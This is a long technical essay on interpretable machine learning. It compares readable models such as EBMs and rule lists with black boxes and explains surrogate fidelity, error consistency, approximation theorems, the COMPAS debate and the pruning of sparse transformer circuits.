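The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is an additive model that uses many small trees to fit one curve per feature, and it can also include interactions between pairs of features. LightGBM should beat it on about 71% of datasets, but by a small margin. If the best method on a dataset had an error of 0.100, these improvability figures would correspond to errors of roughly 0.121 for LightGBM, 0.126 for the EBM and 0.151 for the linear model. The EBM's error would then be only about 0.005 higher than LightGBM's.

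The gap to the best black box is wider. Tabular foundation models are networks pretrained on many tables that make predictions for a new table after reading its labelled rows. Kumo-Tabular's error in the same example would be about 0.105, two points below the EBM's. In the first edition of the benchmark, *TabArena* (2025), LightGBM was only 37 Elo points behind the leader, and it is now almost 550 points behind. *Seldon TFM family* (2026) describes a later version of the leaderboard with 109 entries, where foundation models still lead. A few years ago, arguing that readable models were as good as boosted trees meant comparing them with the strongest methods for tables, but boosted trees no longer hold that position.

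These figures provide little evidence about the accuracy of short rules, because TabArena's 99 entries include no rule list, rule set or single decision tree. An EBM with 30 features has at least 30 curves to read, and the version in the table averages several EBMs. A single tuned EBM has a slightly lower rating, 1,220.

In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 readable methods on 137 regression and 79 two-class datasets. The methods included GOSDT, the exact search for sparse trees, and ordinary decision trees limited to a depth of six. On the classification tasks, the EBM had a slight lead in F1 score, but the scores of nearly all the methods overlapped and no ranking held across datasets. On the regression tasks, the EBM was clearly better than decision trees and linear models. Choosing a short tree over an EBM therefore seems to sacrifice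 little accuracy for many yes-or-no decisions and more for predicting numbers. The study included no black boxes, so it can't show how much accuracy a short tree loses compared with them.

### Why the choice of datasets matters

Other comparisons are more favourable to readable models. *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) evaluated a newer generation of additive models. Billa and colleagues describe the results as strong evidence against the supposed trade-off, although they criticise the narrow choice of datasets and models. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026), the EBM had a better average rank than XGBoost, another boosted-tree method, on a collection of regression datasets. The paper also uses a foundation model to help choose which interactions an additive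 model should include, which narrows the accuracy gap. The foundation model, itself a black box, isn't needed once the additive model is finished.

A ranking averaged over many datasets can hide the cases where a simple model does well, a problem that *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) examines. On a second leaderboard in *TabAbax*, which covers 98 classification datasets and 41 methods, linear models and random forests have almost the same average rank, 29.4 and 28.9. The harmonic mean rank, which gives much more weight to places near the top, is 16.6 for linear models and 22.0 for random forests. Linear models must therefore have ranked near the top on some datasets, despite doing badly overall.

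*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) describes a task where the choice of model hardly affects the score. In one test, the EBM scored 0.8430, the boosted-tree models XGBoost and CatBoost 0.8430 and 0.8439, a neural network 0.8432, and the foundation model TabICL 0.8440. The researchers had decided in advance that a difference of less than 0.005 would not matter, and the EBM was within that margin of every competitor. It took 0.1 seconds to score 88,413 people, while TabICL took over 19 minutes on a graphics chip.

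This is what the Rashomon argument predicts for a noisy task. Survey answers give only limited information about who has heart disease, and five very different methods all seem to have reached the same limit. TabArena suggests that many other tables contain patterns that foundation models pick up and additive models miss. A hospital can't tell from either result which kind of table it has.

### A black box with explanations against an additive model

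A bank that keeps its black-box model usually adds explanations, so it is fairer to compare a readable model with the black box and its explanations together. Selbæk and Hammer (2026) propose a way to do this in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*. If an explanation accurately describes how a model uses its features, people should be able to rebuild the model's predictions from it.

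They turn each explanation into one curve per feature, then add up the curves' values to rebuild a prediction. One method they test, partial dependence, sets everyone's debts to, say, 30% of income, averages the black box's predictions, and subtracts its usual average. Repeating this for other levels of debt gives the whole curve. Suppose the black box's average approval score is 0.60, and the curves give +0.10 for an applicant's low debts, −0.30 for a missed payment and +0.05 for a long-held job. The rebuilt prediction is 0.45. Only the starting level is fitted, so a good result has to come from the explanation itself.

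Another method, SHAP, divides each prediction among the features. Selbæk and Hammer get a curve from it by averaging a feature's contributions over records with similar values of that feature.

They used 13 real datasets and four kinds of black box. Only eight of the datasets are classification tasks, so the AUC figures below must come from those eight:

| Predictor | AUC on the true labels |
|---|---|
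| Black box (average of four kinds) | 0.917 |
| Spline additive model, trained on the labels | 0.900 |
| Rebuilt from SHAP | 0.895 |
| Rebuilt from partial dependence | 0.890 |
| Linear model | 0.883 |
| Rebuilt from LIME | 0.845 |

The additive model's AUC is 0.017 lower than the black box's. Selbæk and Hammer measure what is lost by relying on a black box plus explanations as the gap in AUC between the black box and the rebuilt predictor, which is 0.022 for SHAP. They conclude that a bank can keep the black box's accuracy and give up little of what the additive model would have shown. They think this counts against Rudin but does not settle the debate, because AUC does not measure whether people can audit or contest a decision.

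The comparison is useful, but the conclusion is too favourable to the black box. An additive explanation can't express interactions, and Selbæk and Hammer attribute the black box's remaining lead to them. The explanation therefore leaves out the part of the model that justifies keeping it. If the bank refuses an applicant because of a combination of features that only the black box takes into account, the curves won't show the reason.

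The rebuilt predictor can also have an AUC similar to the black box's without closely following its output. On average over the 13 datasets, the SHAP curves reproduced about 80% of the variation in the black box's output, and the partial dependence curves about 70%. Selbæk and Hammer prove that partial dependence gives the best possible additive summary when the features are independent. They estimate that typical correlations between features lower the share of variation reproduced by only 1% to 2%, but that estimate comes from simulated data with mild correlations. On the real datasets, refitting the weight of each partial dependence curve raised the share from 0.702 to 0.805. By their reasoning, a gain of that size suggests that correlations lower the share more in practice.

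The 0.017 gap also depends on which models were compared. The spline model had no interactions, so an EBM, which can include them, might have come closer to the black boxes. However, 0.917 is an average over four black boxes, and a bank would use the best of them, which would widen the gap. The study includes no short trees or rules, which would probably have lost more accuracy than the spline model did.

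### Images and text

Rudin's claim of equal accuracy is about tables with meaningful features, and it is much less plausible for rules about raw pixels or words. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) points out that decision trees grow large and cumbersome with many features, and that each question in an ordinary tree can use only one feature.

A single pixel gives almost no information about what is in a photograph. If a shape covers 20 pixels and can appear in 100 positions, a pixel-based rule set needs 100 rules with 20 conditions each, or 2,000 conditions, to detect that one shape at one size. A slight change in lighting could make all of these rules fail. This helps explain why FidexGlo needed thousands of rules for its image networks.

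Words are better features than pixels because each has a meaning, but that meaning depends on the words around it. A rule that labels a review negative if it contains "bad" is wrong about "not bad" and misses "dreadful". The builder can add exceptions and synonyms, but the list soon becomes long.

Ordinary image recognition also involves less noise than predicting who will repay a loan, which nobody can do with certainty. People usually agree on whether a photograph shows a cat. The first premise of the Rashomon argument is therefore weak for image recognition, which helps explain why a very complex model does better there.

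A network can learn to turn thousands of pixels into a few concepts, such as "striped" or "has a beak", which a short rule or a sparse layer can then combine. J-Miner had higher fidelity with internal words than with literal ones, which suggests that the choice of features matters a lot.

*XNNTab* (2025) applies the same idea to tabular data, using a sparse autoencoder to turn a neural network's internal values into features that people can interpret. It was more accurate than the other interpretable models on nearly all the datasets in the paper. It matched XGBoost on two datasets and was slightly less accurate on three.

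With learned concepts, however, the reader has to trust the part of the network that detects them. The rule "if it has a beak, predict bird" is easy to understand, but someone still has to find out what activates the network's beak detector. Wong and colleagues also lost far more accuracy by using recognisable features than by making the final layer sparse, so for images, most of the accuracy loss from making a model readable may come from the concepts.

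### How each side reads a small gap

People who favour readable models consider a gap of one or two points in accuracy too small to matter. Changes in the applicants from one year to the next may affect accuracy more, and Rudin found that fixing the data and improving the features helped more than changing the algorithm. A readable model makes that work easier, so a team that starts one point behind might end up ahead. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an older finding that simple models often reach more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones, and recommends starting with a simple model and measuring what each increase in complexity adds.

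People who favour the black box can point out that the same gap looks larger as a share of the remaining errors. An AUC of 0.900 means that the model ranks a random negative case above a random positive one 10% of the time. At 0.917 this falls to 8.3%, which is about a sixth fewer mistakes. In a screening programme that tests a million people, one percentage point of accuracy is 10,000 people, and a model that doctors can read doesn't help a patient whose cancer goes unnoticed.

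Both readings are reasonable, because a point of accuracy matters more in some tasks than in others. A bank might accept 1% more bad loans so it can give every applicant a true reason for its decision. A hospital that uses a model only to decide which scans a radiologist looks at first has less need for reasons, and more to lose from a missed tumour. The argument for readable models also depends on people using their understanding to catch mistakes, which a comparison of accuracy does not test.

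### A fair comparison for one task

A team that wants to know how much accuracy a sparse model would lose on its own task can follow the example of the cardiovascular study. The team should first decide how large a difference would matter and choose a measure that reflects the decision being made. If a missed tumour is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the measure should give it ten times the weight. Setting the margin beforehand prevents people from deciding whether the gap is small or large after they have seen it.

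The team should also decide how large a readable model may be, for example eight leaves or five rules, before training anything. Otherwise the interpretable model can grow until it is as accurate as the black box but too large to read. Both models need the same records and the same amount of work on the features. Comparing a carefully tuned foundation model with a greedy tree on default settings would mostly measure the difference in effort.

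If an exact search with GOSDT proves that no tree of the allowed size does much better on the training records, the team can stop looking for one and attribute the accuracy gap to using such a small tree with those features. The team could still try other features or another type of model.

Finally, the test needs enough new cases, preferably from a later year or another hospital. If two classifiers disagree on 10% of cases, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is about √(0.1/n). With 1,000 test cases that is one percentage point, which is too large to reliably detect a one-point gap. With 10,000 cases it is about 0.3 points, which is small enough. Many disputes about a point of accuracy rest on test sets too small to detect it, and finding no difference on 300 patients does not show that the two models are equally accurate.

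## How faithful a short set of rules can be

If no readable model is accurate enough, a team can keep its black box and describe it with rules. How closely a few rules can match the black box depends on how accurate the rules and the black box are, how long the rules may be, and the shape of the boundary between the classes.

### What two accuracies imply about fidelity

With two classes, two models disagree on a case exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. Let e₁ be the black box's error rate, e₂ the rules' error rate, and b the share of cases that both get wrong. The black box alone is wrong on e₁ − b of the cases, and the rules alone are wrong on e₂ − b. Adding these gives

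disagreement = e₁ + e₂ − 2b.

In the earlier example of 100 loan applications, this is 10% + 12% − 2 × 8% = 6%, so fidelity is 94%.

The two accuracies, 90% and 88%, don't determine how often the models agree. Out of 100 applications, the black box gets 10 wrong and the rule list gets 12 wrong. If they have no errors in common, they disagree on 22 applications and agree on 78. If the rule list repeats all 10 of the black box's errors and adds 2 of its own, they agree on 98. With three or more classes, the models may disagree more often than the formula gives.

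Fidelity also limits how much the two models' accuracies can differ. Each disagreement changes the difference between their numbers of correct answers by at most one, so their accuracies differ by at most 1 − fidelity, for any number of classes. If a surrogate has 94% fidelity to a black box that is right 90% of the time, its accuracy is between 84% and 96%. If the rules are five points less accurate than their black box, their fidelity is at most 95%.

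### Agreement on the black box's errors

Rules can agree with an accurate black box just by being accurate themselves. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, calculate how often two models with accuracies p₁ and p₂ would agree if their errors were unrelated:

p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

For the loan models this is 0.9 × 0.88 + 0.1 × 0.12, or about 80%. Much of the 94% fidelity is therefore weak evidence that the surrogate imitates the black box. It is better to test whether the surrogate reproduces the black box's errors, because predicting the right answers doesn't help it do that.

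Suppose a second rule list gets all 90 of the black box's correct cases right and corrects eight of its ten errors. This list's fidelity is 92%, only two points below the first list's, and its accuracy is 98%. But it repeats only two of the black box's errors, while the first list repeats eight. An analyst who wants to know which applicants the black box misjudges would learn little from the second list.

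The formula for disagreement makes it possible to work out the shared errors from published scores. Here are the results for TREPAN, the tree extractor from 1996, assuming that its accuracy and fidelity figures come from the same test records:

| Task | Fidelity | Share of the network's errors that the tree repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 94.1% | 90% |
| Votes in Congress | 95.9% | 83% |
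| Protein-coding DNA | 92.4% | 58% |
| DNA promoters | 85.7% | 40% |

The trees' fidelity to the network differs by less than two points between heart disease and protein-coding DNA. But the heart disease trees repeated nine in ten of the network's errors, while the protein-coding DNA trees repeated fewer than six in ten.

Geirhos and colleagues turn the comparison with chance into a single score, called error consistency:

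κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The score is 0 if the models' errors are unrelated and 1 if the models are always right and wrong on the same cases. For the loan models it is (0.94 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804), or about 0.69. Geirhos and colleagues used the score to compare image networks with people. On line drawings, and on pictures with the shape of one object and the texture of another, the networks' errors overlapped with people's hardly more than expected by chance. The networks' errors were much more similar to one another.

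In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) interpret κ for two equally accurate models as the share of cases on which one could be copying the other, while answering independently on the rest. Unequal accuracies lower the highest possible κ, which is about 0.90 for the loan models. After a correction for the difference in accuracy, the loan list behaves as if it copied the black box on about 76% of applications.

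The κ score is unreliable when errors are rare. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, its 95% confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 test cases. If one of the models makes no errors, κ is 0 however accurate the other is. The simpler count is also unreliable when errors are rare, since repeating eight errors out of ten is compatible with a true repeat rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%. Testing a very accurate black box this way therefore requires a large test set or a deliberately difficult one.

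Rules can also share a black box's errors without imitating it. Some borrowers default for reasons missing from their records, so any sensible model gets them wrong. The analyst should therefore train rules of the same size on the true labels and count how many of the black box's errors they repeat. This comparison can change the conclusion considerably. J-Miner's scorecards repeated only slightly more of their classifiers' errors than scorecards that Gao and colleagues fitted to the true labels with the same variables.

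### Zhou's fidelity-accuracy dilemma

If a black box rejects a loan applicant who would have repaid, a rule that approves her is more accurate but less faithful to the black box. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, calls this trade-off the fidelity-accuracy dilemma.

Researchers at the time usually judged extracted rules by four criteria from a 1995 review: fidelity, accuracy, consistency (whether rules from different training runs give the same answers) and comprehensibility. They tried to do well on all four. Zhou's own group had published an extraction method with two settings. One gave high fidelity and moderate accuracy, and the other gave moderate fidelity and high accuracy. The group had not said which setting to prefer.

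Zhou would judge rules by accuracy alone if they will replace the network, and by fidelity alone if they are meant to explain a network that stays in use. In the second case, he considers it a drawback if the rules are more accurate than the network, because they then fail to show how it works. Several researchers had found that their extracted rules predicted new cases better than the original network. Forcing such rules to match the network completely would lower their accuracy to the network's level.

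Fidelity and accuracy conflict only on cases that the black box gets wrong. In the loan example, the rule list is wrong on four applications that the black box gets right, and correcting those four would raise both scores. The two goals conflict only on the other ten. If a network is right 99% of the time, they conflict on one case in 100. Short rules often miss far more cases than that, so their length is usually a bigger obstacle than the conflict. The conflict matters most when the black box is inaccurate, which is also when an analyst has most reason to look for its faults.

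### Rules that both explain and decide

Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box*, agrees with Zhou that there is no coherent halfway point between the two goals. He extends the argument to programs that take a series of actions, such as those that drive cars, and criticises researchers who fit a tree for one purpose and test it for another.

In one of Bewley's examples, researchers fitted trees to match the moves of a program that plays a Mario game, then let the trees play. As the trees grew, their score levelled off about 30% below the program's. Increasing the depth from six to seven doubled the size of the tree but did not improve the score. In Bewley's own earlier work on driving programs, the largest trees matched the program on more than 99.9% of test cases, but medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes, so the tree with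 the highest fidelity was not the best one to use for driving.

These cases support Zhou's advice to choose the measure that fits the purpose, but some rules have two purposes. A tree from tree regularization matches its network on most cases but not all, and a doctor might use it both to understand the network and to assess a patient by hand. She would then need to know the tree's fidelity, which is how often it agrees with the network, and its accuracy, which is how often it would be right if she relied on it alone.

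No tree can both match the network and correct it on the same case, but a compromise between the two goals can still make sense. For example, a hospital could ask for the most faithful tree that is at least 85% accurate. It would give up some fidelity to make the tree safe to use by hand, which is reasonable if doctors will use it that way.

The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes another option, hybrid models in which rules decide the cases they cover and a black box decides the rest. For the covered cases, the rules need to be accurate but not faithful to the black box, since it no longer decides them. And if a tree ensemble can be converted exactly into a single tree short enough to read, there is no need to choose between explaining the ensemble and replacing it, because that tree can do both.

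Accuracy can also reveal a gap in an explanation. Suppose a network is right 90% of the time and a simple linear model 88%. A surrogate with 98% fidelity to the network might also be right only 88% of the time. The 2% of cases where they differ would then account for the network's whole advantage over the linear model, which was the reason for using a network. An analyst who ignored accuracy, as Zhou recommends, would not notice this gap. Eshbaugh warns of the same problem in networks that predict numbers.

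### Fidelity at a fixed length

Longer rules usually match a black box better, as J-Miner's did when they used more variables. But the match also depends on the algorithm that finds the rules. If a tree with eight leaves agrees with the black box on 85% of cases, a better algorithm might find another eight-leaf tree that agrees on 91%.

For small problems, exact search can determine how faithful a short set of rules can be. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* points out that methods for finding optimal trees and rule lists also work if the analyst replaces the true labels with the black box's outputs. The analyst can then find the highest fidelity that any tree of the chosen size achieves on the available records. If that is 91%, a higher score requires a larger tree, different features or another kind of model.

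The proof covers only the records in the search. The survey distinguishes fidelity on a finite sample from agreement on every possible input, which is a much stronger requirement. Even if a tree matches its black box on all 1,000 new cases drawn at random, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as about 0.3% (at 95% confidence). It could be much higher for kinds of applicants missing from the sample.

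### When one depth is enough

*A Theory of Interpretable Approximations* (Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) studies mathematically whether a tree's fidelity can be raised as far as desired, and how large the tree would have to become. The paper starts with a classifier, which it calls a concept, and a class of simple yes-or-no questions that a tree may use, such as "is income above t?" for every possible t. It measures the size of a tree by its depth.

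They look for guarantees that hold for every distribution of the data, meaning however the applicants are spread over the possible inputs. They also want the guarantees to hold for every tolerated rate of disagreement ε, whether that is 10% or 0.01%. They prove that exactly one of these statements is true for any given concept and class of questions:

- **Not approximable:** for some distribution, no tree gets arbitrarily close to the concept.
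- **Approximable but not interpretable:** for every distribution, some tree gets as close as desired, but no general limit on depth exists, even one that depends on ε.
- **Uniformly interpretable:** one fixed depth is enough for every distribution and every ε.

The theorem requires the class of questions to have a bounded VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that the questions can divide in every possible way. For example, straight lines in a plane can divide the corners of a triangle in all eight ways, but they can't divide any set of four points in all 16 ways, so their VC dimension is 3. Questions that compare one of a fixed number of features with a cut-off also have a bounded VC dimension.

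The theorem rules out a concept that keeps needing more questions as the allowed disagreement ε shrinks, such as five for 10%, ten for 1% and fifteen for 0.1%. If such a schedule works for every distribution, some fixed depth also works for every distribution and every ε. When the VC dimension is unbounded, Bressan and colleagues can prove only that the depth grows at most in proportion to log(1/ε), and they do not know whether a fixed depth would be enough.

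### A disc with and without a margin

Bressan and colleagues illustrate the three cases with a unit ball, which in two dimensions is a disc of radius 1. The classifier labels a point positive if it lies inside the disc.

Suppose the tree can use only a point's horizontal position. The centre of the disc and a point two units directly above it have the same horizontal position, so every such tree gives them the same label. If half the data lies at each point, each tree misclassifies half the data, so none of them can approximate the disc.

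Now suppose each split in the tree can test which side of any straight line a point lies on. A polygon with enough sides can follow the edge of the disc as closely as desired, but the number of sides needed depends on how close the data lies to the edge. The corners of a regular octagon drawn around the disc are about 1.08 from the centre. If the outside points all lie at a distance of 1.001, spread evenly around the disc, the octagon wrongly includes about nine in ten of them. A regular polygon around the disc needs 71 sides to exclude them all. Because the data can always lie closer to the edge, no fixed depth is enough, so the disc is approximable but not interpretable.

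This changes if there is a margin with no data in it, such as between distances 1 and 1.1 from the disc's center. The octagon's boundary then fits entirely in the gap, so the octagon makes no errors. A tree can test the octagon's sides one at a time, so eight tests are enough for every distribution with this margin and every ε. With a margin of 0.01, a regular polygon around the disc needs 23 sides to fit in the gap. The same argument works for a ball in any number of dimensions, where the required depth depends on the margin and the number of dimensions.

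Ordinary decision rules have a similar difficulty with slanted boundaries. Suppose a bank approves applicants whose income is greater than their debts, and both amounts range from 0 to 100,000 dollars. A decision tree that compares one amount at a time with a cut-off has to follow this boundary in steps. If the two amounts always differ by at least 10,000 dollars, five steps are enough, and the tree needs at most four comparisons to find the right step and check the debts. If the difference can be as small as 1,000 dollars, the tree needs 50 steps and up to seven comparisons.

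### The size of the constant

A tree of fixed depth can still be too large to read. If the bank records income and debts in whole dollars, there is always a small gap between the classes, so a tree of fixed depth can separate them. A tree that finds the exact income and then checks the debts needs at most 18 questions, but it has about 200,000 leaves. A clerk could follow one path through it, but the whole tree is too long for anyone to read as a description of the bank's policy.

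Bressan and colleagues' proof also allows very large constants. It starts from trees of some depth d that do slightly better than a coin toss on every distribution. On any finite set of inputs, a majority vote among r such trees can match the concept exactly. Joining the trees end to end, as in the exact conversion of a tree ensemble, turns the vote into one tree of depth at most r × d. The finite set can be chosen to represent the whole distribution as closely as ε requires, without changing r or d. If d is 3 and r is 50, the depth limit is 150 questions. A much shallower tree may exist, but the theorem gives no practical estimate of the smallest depth.

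If no such d exists, then for every depth there is some distribution on which trees of that depth are barely more accurate than a coin toss. The proof mixes these distributions into a single one for which no depth limit is enough. The required depth is therefore either fixed or unlimited, with no cases in between.

The theorem also leaves open how to find a suitable tree and how much data or computing time the search would take. The depth is fixed, but the tree may have to change with the distribution and ε. A bank whose applicants change might therefore need a new tree of the same depth. Bressan and colleagues prove a similar result, also with three cases, for other measures of size, including the size of a logical circuit.

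### Predicting fidelity before building the rule

An analyst can estimate fidelity in advance for one narrow kind of simplification. In *How Simple Can It Get?*, Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026) start with a classifier that multiplies features together, each raised to a fitted power, and turns the result into a probability. The formula can be inspected, but with 42 features it is hard to read. The researchers drop the least important features and replace each remaining power with its sign, +1 or −1. For loans, the result is a rule such as "predict default when total interest received is high, total payment is low, time since the last payment is high, and four other conditions hold".

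The rule still uses the exact feature values to rank applicants, but it no longer takes into account that some features matter more than others. Lumadjeng and colleagues measure fidelity by comparing this ranking with the original one. Their measure, Kendall's τ, is the share of pairs of applicants that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders. If the rankings agree on 87% of pairs and disagree on 13%, τ is 0.74. (The version they use, τ_b, also adjusts for ties.)

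The logarithm of the original score is a weighted sum of the logarithms of the features, with the fitted powers as weights. The correlation between this sum and the simplified one is

ρ = βᵀCd / √(βᵀCβ × dᵀCd),

where β is the list of fitted powers, d is the list of their signs (with 0 for dropped features), and C records how the logarithms of the features vary together. The expression βᵀCd means the sum of β_j × C_jk × d_k over all pairs of features j and k. If the logarithms of the features follow a bell-shaped distribution, or another from the same family, the predicted fidelity is

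τ = (2/π) × arcsin(ρ).

Suppose two uncorrelated features have equal variance and powers of 3 and 1. Replacing both powers with 1 gives a ρ of 4/√20, or about 0.89, and a predicted τ of 0.70. If both powers were 2, the replacement would not change the ranking, and τ would be 1. Correlations between features can raise or lower the fidelity. With powers of 3 and 1, a correlation of 0.9 raises the predicted τ to 0.93, while a correlation of −0.5 lowers it to 0.55.

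The prediction needs only the fitted model and its training data. Lumadjeng and colleagues tested it on four financial datasets, with five training runs on each:

| Dataset | Predicted τ (mean) | Observed τ_b (mean) | Average size of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan default | 0.578 | 0.568 | 0.024 |
| Credit-card default | 0.731 | 0.744 | 0.019 |
| Credit-card fraud | 0.614 | 0.614 | 0.008 |
| Online account fraud | 0.759 | 0.831 | 0.236 |

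On the first three datasets, the predicted fidelity was never off by more than 0.039, a small error given that observed fidelity in those 15 runs ranged from 0.25 to 0.83. An analyst could use the prediction to reject a poor simplification without building or testing it.

The predictions failed on the account fraud data. In one run ρ was 0.973, which predicts a τ of about 0.85, but the observed τ was 0.44. The most important features in this data count how many accounts share an internet address or a device. These counts take few distinct values, so many accounts have tied scores, which makes the conversion from ρ to τ inaccurate. The averages in the table hide much of this failure because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Checking the training data for features with few distinct values would give some warning.

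Even a correct prediction of fidelity does not show how well the rule will perform. On credit-card default, the simplified rule identified defaulters as well as the full formula did, scoring 0.381 against the formula's 0.380 on a measure suited to rare outcomes, although τ_b was only 0.744. On loan default, where τ_b was 0.568, the score fell from 0.886 to 0.642. A bank could accept the first rule as a replacement for its formula, but should not use it to explain why the original formula ranked one customer above another.

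## Does agreement on outputs show how a model decides?

A surrogate can match its black box on every record a bank holds and still use a different feature. Suppose the bank knows whether each of 1,000 past applicants works full time and whether each has health insurance through an employer. Every full-time job in the town comes with insurance and no part-time job does, so 600 applicants have both and 400 have neither. The black box approves the applicants who work full time, and the surrogate approves those who have insurance. They agree on all 1,000 applicants, so fidelity is 100%.

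Then a large employer stops offering insurance, and 150 of the next 1,000 applicants work full time without it. The black box approves these 150 people and the surrogate refuses them, so fidelity falls to 85%. The surrogate was misleading even before this, because the bank would still have refused a loan to an applicant who read it and took a part-time job with insurance.

Collecting more records from the same town would not have helped. Two yes-or-no facts give four kinds of applicant, and the bank has seen only two. A classifier can approve or refuse each of the other two, so four rules match the black box on every applicant the bank has seen: "full-time job", "insurance", "both" and "either".

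An analyst who can query the black box can tell these rules apart by testing it on two invented applicants, a full-time worker without insurance and a part-time worker with it. TREPAN would generate such applicants because it draws each feature independently. A method that generates only realistic applicants would mostly preserve the correlation between full-time work and insurance and miss the difference between the rules. Repeating an extraction may also reveal that several features fit equally well, since trees extracted from the same forest can use different splits.

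Even agreement on every possible input does not show that two models work the same way inside, because two networks can produce the same output with different internal algorithms (*Understanding AI from the Inside*). For example, one program might check whether two yes-or-no inputs differ by subtracting one from the other, while another might look up the answer in a four-row table. If a bank used one of these programs, an engineer would need to know which one in order to edit it, but a loan applicant who wants to know what to change would not.

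Some researchers treat similar outputs as enough to show how a model decides. *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (2021) trains 8,922 simple models, one per medical code, to imitate a network that predicts the codes. It calls them "faithful by design" because training makes their outputs similar to the network's. Similar outputs establish fidelity, but if two symptoms nearly always appear together in patients' records, a simple model may rely on one while the network relies on the other.

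### COMPAS and race

Rudin's example of a surrogate with a rule about race works the same way, although race, age and criminal history are not perfectly correlated. A surrogate can also give weight to the wrong feature because its form is too simple, which is her objection to ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS.

Suppose a risk score depends only on age, and is 8 at age 20, 4 at age 35 and 3 at age 50. In group A, half the people are 20 and half are 50. In group B, everyone is 35. The formula

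score = 9.83 − age/6 + 1.5 × (1 for group A, 0 for group B)

reproduces everyone's score, apart from rounding. It seems to show that people in group A get 1.5 extra points because of their group, but the real score ignores the group. The formula needs the extra term only because it treats the effect of age as a straight line.

In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) looked for a curve of this kind in COMPAS. Its documentation describes the score as a weighted sum of the defendant's age, the age at first arrest, and several subscales built from a questionnaire. Only the two age terms can lower the score. The lowest score at each age should therefore belong to people whose first arrest is the current one and who have no points on the subscales. If the documentation is right, these lowest scores should lie on a straight line.

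In the data from Broward County, the general score before conversion to the 1-to-10 scale fell with age by about 0.056 a year up to 33, 0.032 a year from 33 to 50, and 0.021 a year after that. When Rudin and colleagues subtracted this nonlinear effect of age, they found that what remained did not necessarily depend on race.

This is a good reason to reject ProPublica's inference from its linear model, but it does not show that COMPAS is neutral about race. Rudin and colleagues had no data for the 22 questionnaire items about work, education and drug use, and had to assume that the effects of the inputs are additive. They acknowledge that only the designers of COMPAS could verify their hypotheses. They also note that some questions, such as how hard it is to find a job above the minimum wage, are closely tied to a person's economic circumstances.

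A more flexible surrogate would not solve the problem of missing data. Another group fitted an additive model to COMPAS, with a curve for each feature, and Rudin and colleagues think this is probably the right form. But if younger defendants tend to give different answers to questions missing from the data, the curve for age will include the effect of those answers.

### Audits that need only the outputs

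People who use surrogates can reply that many audits don't require knowing how a model works. An auditor who wants to know whether a bank approves men and women at the same rate only has to count approvals. Likewise, anyone with the scores and later court records can check whether COMPAS wrongly labels Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. ProPublica found that it does, and that finding does not depend on ProPublica's linear model.

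This reply is right about such questions, but answering them does little to identify the cause. Rudin and colleagues found that a model based only on age is as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure. A model that never uses race can therefore have unequal error rates. To find out whether race itself affects the score, someone could change only the recorded race and see whether the score changes, but this requires access to the model.

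Even an auditor who cares only about a black box's behaviour should examine its outputs, not the surrogate's. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) reports a rule list that agreed with a model on about 91% of cases while showing less than half its measured unfairness. A regulator who saw only the rule list would underestimate how differently the model treats the two groups.

### Rules with no exceptions in the data

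A summary of a model's behaviour is more reliable if it has no known exceptions. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives such summaries, as rules, for a model that predicts default on the FICO data. One rule covers people with an external risk score of at most 63 and card balances of at least 73% of their credit limit. The model predicts a high risk of default for all 700 people in the data who meet both conditions.

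To build a rule for one high-risk applicant, the algorithm looks for the fewest conditions that the applicant meets and that every low-risk applicant in the data fails at least once. It then looks for a rule of about the same length that covers more people. The analyst can allow one or two extra conditions to increase the coverage:

| Extra conditions allowed | Average conditions per rule | Applicants whose rule covers fewer than ten people |
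|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.9 | 4.7% |
| 1 | 3.6 | 1.2% |
| 2 | 4.4 | 0.2% |

Each rule took less than seven seconds to find. The main benefit is consistency between customers. If a bank refuses an applicant and gives such a rule as the reason, nobody in the data who met the same conditions got a better prediction.

The next applicant could still be an exception. If someone had chosen the rule before seeing the data, 700 cases without an exception would suggest, at 95% confidence, that the true exception rate is at most about 0.4%. But the algorithm searched for rules with no exceptions, so some of the rules it found may have none partly by luck, and their true exception rates may be higher.

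A rule without exceptions can also use the wrong feature. In the town where insurance and full-time work always go together, "approve if the applicant has insurance" covers 600 people and has no exceptions. Chen and colleagues accept this limit. They call their rules "summary-explanations" and write that the rules describe patterns in the model's predictions rather than explain its computations. In their case, the bank does not need the rules to explain the computations, because the model is additive and people can inspect its full calculation.

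### Circuits that exist only after pruning

Researchers can make the same mistake when they study a network's internal units. A circuit is part of the network, not a separate imitation, but researchers usually find it by searching for a small set of nodes that gives the right outputs. Drori replicated Gao and colleagues' work on weight-sparse transformers and then tested whether the circuits reflect what the full models do.

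Drori trained sparse and dense models on simple stories and pruned them for three tasks. In the first, the model continues a sentence such as "when Rita went home," with "he" or "she". In the second, the sentence has two names, as in "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", and the model must choose "him" or "her" to match the first name. In the third, it decides whether a sentence ends in a full stop or a question mark. The sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on the first two tasks, as Gao and colleagues had found on Python code. On the third task, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits. The circuits also looked interpretable.

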